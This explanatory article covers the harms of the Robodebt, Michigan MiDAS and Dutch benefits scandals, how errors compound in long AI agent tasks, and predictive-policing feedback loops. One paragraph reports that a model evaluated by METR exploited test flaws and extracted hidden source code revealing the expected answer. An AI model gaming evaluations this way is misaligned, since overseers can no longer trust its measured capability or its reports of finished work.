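Robodebt's penalty rested on a second mistake. The law allowed a penalty only if someone had failed to report a change in income, and the department seems to have assumed that this was true of anyone with an averaged debt. The woman in the worked example reported her income correctly, so the extra A$260 penalises her for a discrepancy created by averaging.

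Other organisations then treated the debt as fact. The department deducted money from the benefits of people who still received them. When former recipients did not respond, it could have their tax refunds seized, and it sent private debt collectors after them. The collectors had no payslips that would have shown them the debt was false. In June 2018, a minister approved a plan to let officials stop people with these debts from leaving the country.

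The commission found that people borrowed, used credit cards or drew down their retirement savings to repay the department, Information Age reported. If the woman in the example put the A$2,860 on a credit card at 20% interest and paid it off after a year, she would pay A$572 in interest. A refund from the department would return the A$2,860 but not the interest. If she also missed rent payments, she might have a bad tenancy record that the refund would not erase.

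In Michigan, the state seized paychecks, income tax refunds and other assets without due process because of the false findings, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022). Bridge Michigan described a woman near Detroit who declared bankruptcy and an electrician whose wife cried when he learned before Christmas that the state was demanding $13,000. In the Netherlands, the repayment demands contributed to serious financial trouble. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes.

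Some of the harm grew because governments applied the same faulty systems to more years. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reported a state lawyer's disclosure in court that Michigan had also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims from the six years before its launch. Australia likewise extended Robodebt to five more financial years. These decisions repeated the original mistake but did not compound it, because a false debt for one year did not make a false debt for another year more likely. An agency can find repeated mistakes by searching its files for every use of the rule, but those files won't show later harms such as a claimant's credit card interest or broken lease.

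### What the software did and what people did

Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Even if programmers had fixed these faults, the scheme would still have produced false debts, because the averaging that officials had asked for also created them.

Adding staff did not solve the problem either, because they had to apply the same wrong rule. From July 2015, before the online system existed, employees ran a manual version of the scheme that greatly increased the department's use of averaging. In 2017, the department added a manual step before the software could average anyone's income, but the department continued to use averaging.

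The commission put most of the blame on senior officials and ministers. It found that one official, Mark Withnell, had acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about the legal advice. The Dutch court likewise apologized for its own interpretation of the law. In Michigan, the software played a larger part in the individual accusations, but the agency decided to let them take effect unchecked.

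Automation let officials pursue far more people. Australian staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, and Robodebt sent that many notices every week. Officials could have adopted averaging without a computer, but they could not have applied it to so many people so cheaply. The low cost also removed a reason to look first at the cases where an overpayment was most likely.

### Refunds and compensation

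Australia came closest to restoring the money. In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The refunds could not undo the years when people were short of that money.

Compensation for the other effects has taken longer. A first class action settlement provided A$112 million, but it did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

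AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026. In September, Parliament passed a law exempting them from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). Without the exemption, compensation for a false benefit debt could have counted as income and reduced the recipient's benefits. A dispute over the share owed to the company that had funded the lawsuit continued into the second half of the year, when the company appealed (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

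The Netherlands chose a flat payment of €30,000 per household, which is quick to calculate but only loosely matches what each family lost. Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, the benefits office's page, explains that former partners do not get a separate €30,000. In 2021 the government set aside €1.3 billion for former partners, children and people mistreated over other benefits. Children were to receive €2,000 to €10,000, depending on age, and the government expected about 95,000 to qualify, according to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021). Parents who can show larger losses, such as a lost job or damaged health, can apply for more, but Kiddie.nl reports that the process has been slow and many are still waiting.

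The light check may also have led to many mistakes in the opposite direction. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) relayed an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on internal documents and seven sources close to the scheme, which reported that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. If that is right, the payments cost at least €600 million. A stricter check would have saved money, but real victims would have had to wait longer and prove their honesty to the government again. Reclaiming the money now would mean sending large, unexpected demands to parents who had relied on the government's decision.

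In Michigan, compensation depended on when the agency took the money. A 2017 settlement committed the agency to review its fraud findings, and a lawyer involved expected more than 35,000 people to have theirs reversed. A separate settlement in 2022 provided $20 million. The University of Michigan STPP (2024), a public policy programme, wrote that claimants would receive more than 100% of what the agency had falsely said they owed. But according to the AI Incident Database, people qualified only if the agency had seized their pay or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded those who had lost money earlier because of the same software and the same kind of false finding.

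### Deaths and children taken into care

The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt contributed to suicides. It identified two such deaths, both of young men, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". In a passage quoted by The Canberra Times, Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair" that the scheme caused them. Nobody has established how many people died this way. Counting everyone who died after receiving a debt notice would not give the number, because some of them would have died anyway and suicide usually has several causes.

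The department had known since September 2015 that one man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. It should have marked him as vulnerable in his file but did not. By July 2017, the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two suicides in which relatives thought the scheme had been a factor. AAP News' *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reported the commission's finding that the deaths may have prompted reviews of individual cases but never led to a review of the whole scheme. Such a review could have prevented some of the later harm, whatever it concluded about the deaths.

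The evidence for a causal link is weaker for the Dutch children. The national statistics office found that authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021). Later reports put the number above 1,600. These figures don't show how many of the children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar families whom the tax office never accused.

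The Dutch government accepts part of the connection between the unfair claims and children's placement in care. In *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), Minister Struycken describes young people who suffered first from the claims and then from being placed in care, without enough recognition of what was causing their families' problems. On this account, the tax office and the youth protection system both failed, and the second failure might have been avoidable even after the first. *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) describes the government's offer of free legal aid and help from a support team for affected families. This may help some parents and children live together again, but the children will still have spent part of their childhood away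 from home.

### Who has been held to account

Official findings against individuals have gone furthest in Australia. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), whose March 2026 report, *Operation Myrtleford*, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior official in that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither of them to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was not strong enough for a criminal trial. Key admissions from its own investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings.

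The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC considered Morrison entitled to rely on his department's advice. This seems to conflict with the Royal Commission's view that he was not entitled to rely on contradictory advice without asking further questions, but the two bodies were answering different questions. A minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations recommended in the Royal Commission's sealed chapter are now complete.

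The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Some would have exposed income averaging much earlier, such as publishing the rules behind automated decisions and the tribunal's first-level rulings on social security. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, where the law allows.

### How common are such failures?

Nobody can estimate from these three cases what share of automated benefit systems fail this badly. The cases are well documented because they had enough victims to attract journalists, lawyers and official inquiries. A system that wrongly took money from 200 people might never lead to a class action, and its victims might each assume the mistake was their own. Famous cases also leave out agencies that notice a bad rule in its first week and drop it, since these don't become the subject of a Royal Commission.

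A fair estimate would require listing all the systems in use, including those nobody has complained about, and checking a random sample of each one's decisions against the original evidence. Australia's department did something close to this in 2014, when it compared averaged debts with manual calculations. It found the problem before the scheme began but still went ahead with it.

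## Why do small errors add up over a long sequence of steps?

An AI agent can get nearly every step of a long task right and still fail. Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new database in 100 steps, and each step has a 99% chance of going right. If the job needs every step to be right, it will probably fail.

### Independent errors

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes the 100-step migration without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step would increase this to about 90%.

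| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the whole sequence without an error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Making errors ten times rarer therefore makes the achievable sequence about ten times longer.

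The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that one mistake doesn't affect the chance of another, and that nobody repairs a mistake. When these assumptions fail, the actual success rate can be higher or lower than pⁿ. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 90% of runs, but misreads its instructions in the other 10% and gets each step wrong 10% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, yet it completes 100 steps without a mistake in 90% of runs, because all its mistakes occur in the other 10%.

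Independent errors add up but don't compound, since a mistake at step 10 doesn't make a mistake at step 11 more likely. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, the expected number of wrong steps is n(1 − p). At p = 0.99, that is one error over 100 steps and two over 200, although the chance of a run with no errors falls exponentially. A batch of 100 separate refunds would therefore include one wrong refund on average, but when each step builds on the one before, a single mistake can ruin all the later steps.

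### One mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

Errors can grow faster than this when a mistake changes the situations the system faces next. Researchers worked this out for imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a good driver, who almost never drifts to the edge of the road. If the program drifts there, it has few examples of how to get back, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

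*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a limit that Ross and Bagnell derived on how badly errors can add up. Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert encounters. Suppose the penalty at each step is at most 1.

Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, its error rate at that step in the expert's situations. After that, the learner may be somewhere the recordings never covered, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T. Adding up the possibilities gives

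(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) × T = Tε × T = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. The table shows the expected number of wrong steps when ε is 0.1%.

| Steps (T) | Each mistake affects only its own step | Every step after the first mistake is also wrong | The bound, T²ε |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
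| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Doubling the length of a run doubles the number of wrong steps in the second column and nearly quadruples it in the third. The faster growth must eventually slow down, because a run can't have more wrong steps than steps. But for small error rates, quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous item. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the program's own last prediction, so one error leads to the next.

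### Practising with the expert's help

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The researchers add these labels to the data, train the learner again, and repeat. The program that drifted to the edge of the road now has examples of how to steer back.

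The new guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner can be compared with the expert by replacing the expert's actions with the learner's, one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u times the chance that the learner's action at that step is wrong. Over T steps, the added cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches.

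If the expert can always recover within three steps, u is about 3 and the limit on the extra cost, uTε, grows in proportion to T. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that limit is 0.6, compared with 40 under the quadratic bound. But if one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u is about as large as T and the limit is again about T²ε. DAgger therefore guarantees slower growth only when mistakes are recoverable.

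The researchers tested the method on two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier approaches. The learner can practise safely in a game because a crash harms no one. Training on a real road or a hospital ward would mean letting an imperfect learner get into dangerous situations, although the expert can take control for part of the time. The method also needs an expert who can label thousands of situations. Because the expert supplies the correct answers, the system can learn from data shaped by its own decisions. A lender that retrains on last year's loans also uses data shaped by its own decisions, but it doesn't have the correct answers.

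### When growth is linear and when it is quadratic

Later theory suggests that plain imitation is often less fragile than the quadratic bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty based on how much probability the learner gave to the expert's action, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The older argument adds up the chance of a first mistake at every step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run. This chance shrinks with more demonstrations and needn't rise with the length of the run, which removes one factor of T from the error bound.

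How the guaranteed loss grows then depends on the problem. These results apply to an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation.

| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward has a fixed cap | No growth with length | Linear growth |
| Every step can earn a reward | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |

A driver uses much the same rule in the tenth minute as in the first, so every part of a recording helps in learning that rule. If each step needed its own rule, a longer task would require learning more rules from the same number of recordings. Quadratic growth can also return when the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, though here too the growth is linear if mistakes are easy enough to recover from.

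In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't grow as the task got longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. The theory mostly assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which may not be true of a small model copying a skilled person. The quadratic bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues showed that it can be a poor forecast of what a well-trained imitator will do.

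### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model bases each word it writes partly on what it has already written, so its mistakes become part of its input. Sinha and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by giving models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

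All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the task went on. Even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been below 95.5% on every turn, including the first.

The likely explanations were that the growing length of the conversation made the task harder or that the model's earlier mistakes led it to make new ones. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

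The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't make the arithmetic harder. They suggest a more likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and it is a compounding error in the strict sense because earlier errors make later ones more likely. Larger models coped better with length but were still vulnerable to their own mistakes.

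In tests of Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the models didn't refer back to their previous answers in their reasoning. Their training may also have made them aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

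Asking models to check their work improved some of them at first, but they reached their context limit sooner because each check added to the conversation. Others made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, since a running total needs only the last correct figure. But an agent in the middle of a database migration may need an instruction from the first step, so it can't safely discard its older turns.

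Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and still be right at least 80% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Under the independent-error model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

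Adding numbers is an artificial task that a computer program would do perfectly, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on more realistic tests. They judged that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a simulated household test. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective in such tasks.

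Long tasks can also go wrong in ways that an error rate per step doesn't describe. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in controlled increments and collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models. As the tasks grew, faulty plans and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. In one example, an agent migrating a database deleted the backup before finishing the data transfer. Each command may have worked as intended, but running them in that order made a recoverable failure irreversible.

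### Half-lives and declining failure rates

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one agent might write a program in three actions and another in 30. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on software tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A ten-hour horizon refers to ten hours of the human's work, and the agent is usually several times faster.

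In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for these curves. An agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of success on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life and also its 50% horizon. This is the independent-error model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

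A constant failure rate fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

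In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change with task length. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord dropped the constant rate because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

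The difference is large away from the 50% point. The table compares three hypothetical workers who all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If the failure rate falls over the course of a task, agents will do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant rate would predict. A falling rate might mean that an agent that has understood a task and made a good start is less likely to fail later. But METR's data record only whether an agent succeeded and how long the task takes a human, not when in a run the agent went wrong. The decline therefore comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from observing agents become more reliable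 during a run.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. At ten hours, an agent fails nearly all of the first group and completes 93% of the second, so it succeeds about 47% of the time overall. At 20 hours, the overall success rate is still about 44%. The hourly failure rate appears to drop sharply, even though it is constant for each task.

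There is good evidence of such a mixture. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that how long a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, but five-hour tasks are much harder than 30-minute ones.

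This also helps explain how the failure rate can fall even though self-conditioning makes errors more frequent as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues watched accuracy change within one task, while Hamilton compared many tasks. An agent on a software task can also notice a failed test and fix the cause, whereas a run of additions is flawless only if every total is right. The data don't yet support one general law. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on them.

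### Does compounding rule out long tasks?

If every word a language model writes carries a fixed chance of an error that the model can never correct, a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues trace the assumptions of constant accuracy and no repair to AI researcher Yann LeCun's presentation in a 2023 debate, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on both assumptions.

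Errors add up more slowly when an agent can repair them. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs none of them, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error. If it catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes in time, only 0.1% of its steps cause lasting trouble, and its chance rises to 90%. Making a tenth as many mistakes would have the same effect. Using a better model can also reduce the number of mistakes.

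METR's measurements show that agents can complete much longer tasks than they could at the time of LeCun's talk. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the achievable length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At a constant failure rate, an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute half-life would complete a 40-hour task less than once in a trillion attempts.

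So agents can complete long tasks despite compounding errors, at least in software, but longer tasks require a lower rate of unrepaired errors. METR's results can't show how much of the progress came from avoiding mistakes and how much from repairing them, because a run that recovers from an error counts as a success just like a flawless one. But according to Ord, k has hardly changed as models improved, so newer agents seem to fail less at every task length, while their success rate still falls faster than humans' as tasks get longer.

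Repairing an error also depends on noticing it. A program that crashes produces an error message, but a poor choice of research direction may not look like a mistake for months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, its staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

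Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that either set of measurements is wrong, but a company can't infer its own agents' reliability from METR's chart.

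The exact horizons are uncertain even for the tasks that METR uses. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version of the test it introduced in January, and it estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth is much better established than the horizon of any one model.

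Cheating causes a different problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Someone who delegates a long task has a similar problem if the agent passes the final check without doing the work.

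### Rare, costly failures

A 50% horizon is the task length at which half of an agent's attempts fail. Like the accuracy that systems A and B shared, it doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. An agent that leaves files unchanged when it fails can have the same horizon as one that destroys data nobody had backed up. A successful run can also do damage, such as deleting a file that the automatic scoring never checks.

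Many jobs need a success rate far above 50%, and horizons at those levels are very uncertain. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolations from the existing data differ widely. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes, whereas a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 31 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

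Measuring rare failures directly takes many runs. METR typically uses about 1,000 for each model, six on every task. If none of 1,000 independent runs destroyed any data, we could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about three in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without data loss. Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than independent runs because they tend to succeed or fail together. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day would lose data about ten times a day.

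Error correction helps least with irreversible errors, which are the most important ones here. An agent that notices it has sent a client's records to a stranger can still complete the task, but it can't take the records back.

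## How do a system's decisions distort the data it learns from?

An AI agent's mistake mostly harms the task it is working on, but when a system learns from the results of its own decisions, a mistake can also enter its data and affect people it has not dealt with yet. In predictive policing, the best-known example, software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime is most likely, and the police send patrols there. The offences officers find there then become data for the next forecast.

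Patrols add nothing to the records about streets they don't visit, however much crime occurs there. The records therefore reflect both crime and police attention, and the software that learns from them cannot separate the two.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared where police made drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with estimates of where drug users lived. The estimates combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas, but estimated drug use varied little across the city.

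Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, to the police records for each day of 2011. It treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. The forecast rate for area r at time t is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its past incidents. An incident at time tᵢ raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at rate ω. The formula does not include race, but the software would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

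That result involved no feedback, because the software only reproduced a pattern already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. They added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts, which then put a growing share of the city's crime in the targeted areas. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows what happens if patrols find extra crime but not how much they find.

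A map of where drug users live is also an imperfect map of drug crime, since people may sell drugs far from home. HRDAG, the research group that published the Oakland data, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map being right. The Markup (2021) pointed out a more basic limit, that the study used no predictions a police force had actually received.

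### Two districts with equal crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer patrols the district matching its colour. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise, only the original ball goes back.

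Suppose that two districts, North and South, have equal crime and one recorded incident each. Each district's chance of getting the next patrol equals its share of the records, and every patrol records exactly one more incident where it goes. The first patrol is equally likely to go to either district. If it goes North, North has two of the three records, so its chance of getting the second patrol is 2/3. If North gets that one too, its chance of getting the third is 3/4.

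| Patrols so far | Possible records (North–South) | Chance of each |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 1–1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2–1, 1–2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3–1, 2–2, 1–3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4–1, 3–2, 2–3, 1–4 | 1/4 |

An even split after two patrols can happen in two ways, each with a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/3. In general, after n patrols, each of the n + 1 possible splits has a chance of 1/(n + 1). After 100 patrols, a split with all 100 in North is therefore as likely as one with 50 in each district. If the police had tossed a coin every day instead, the even split would have had a chance of about 8%, and 100 patrols to North would have been practically impossible.

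North's share eventually settles because each new record matters less than the one before. The third patrol can change the share by 15 percentage points, but the thousandth changes it by less than a tenth of a point. Nothing pulls the share back towards a half. When North has three of four records, there is a 3/4 chance that its share rises to 4/5 and a 1/4 chance that it falls to 3/5, so its expected share is still 3/4. Luck in the first few dozen patrols therefore largely determines the long-run share, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols, even though crime is the same in both.

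In general, the long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial numbers of records. When there are more initial records, chance affects the share less and past policing affects it more. If North starts with 150 records and South with 50 because officers used to patrol North more, North's share will usually settle within about six points of 75%. If officers find a crime on only some of their visits, the result is the same but takes longer to appear.

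The problem arises because the system counts the crimes patrols find but not the number of patrols it took to find them. A thousand patrols that found 100 crimes suggest the same crime rate as 100 patrols that found ten, but in the urn they count as ten times the evidence.

### When one district has slightly more crime

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% of the time in South. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give South about 52% of them. But they prove that South's share will approach 100%, because each patrol there adds slightly more records on average, which brings South more patrols and so even more records.

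This theorem describes the limit but not how quickly the system approaches it. On average, North's records grow as the 10/11 power of South's. If each district started with 100 records, South would have only about 60% of the total when it reached 10,000 records. It would need more than three trillion records to reach 90%. For districts this similar, the starting records and early luck matter far more in practice than the eventual takeover.

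The takeover is faster when the crime rates differ more or when the system drops old records, as PredPol's algorithm does by using only a limited window of past data. Dropping them keeps the total small, so new records continue to change each district's share. A district can also lose its last record, and in the urn model it then never gets another patrol.

### Discounting discoveries by patrol frequency

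Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding a larger share of the incidents discovered in places that get more patrols. If North gets 90% of the patrols and South gets 10%, the police delete each incident discovered in North with a probability of 90% and each one discovered in South with a probability of 10%.

If 900 of 1,000 patrols go to North, where the crime rate is 10%, and 100 go to South, where it is 11%, they find on average 90 crimes in North and 11 in South. If the police then keep only 10% of the North records and 90% of the South records, they are left with an average of 9 and 9.9, which matches the 10-to-11 ratio of the crime rates. The police could also keep every record and weight each one in inverse proportion to the frequency of patrols in its area, which is a standard method for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others.

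The correction changes only the data, so a police force could use it with software whose code it cannot see. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol forecasts 300 times. The uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly, while the corrected ones were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio.

The correction works only if officers find crime at a rate that matches the true rate. If they search more people per hour in North, a record from North will still count for too much after the correction. The method also has no data to correct in a district that gets no patrols.

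### Crimes that the public reports

When someone calls the police about a burglary, the call creates a record whether or not a patrol was nearby. Districts with few patrols therefore still produce data, which weakens the feedback loop.

Ensign and colleagues derived how much. Let λ be the quieter district's true share of crime and x its long-run share of records. Then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ],

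where κ is the total weighted rate of reported crime in both districts, divided by the weighted difference between their rates of discovered crime. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, κ is 21 for the districts with rates of 10% and 11%. South then ends up with 53.6% of the patrols. Without any reports it would have approached 100%, and its proportionate share is 52.4%.

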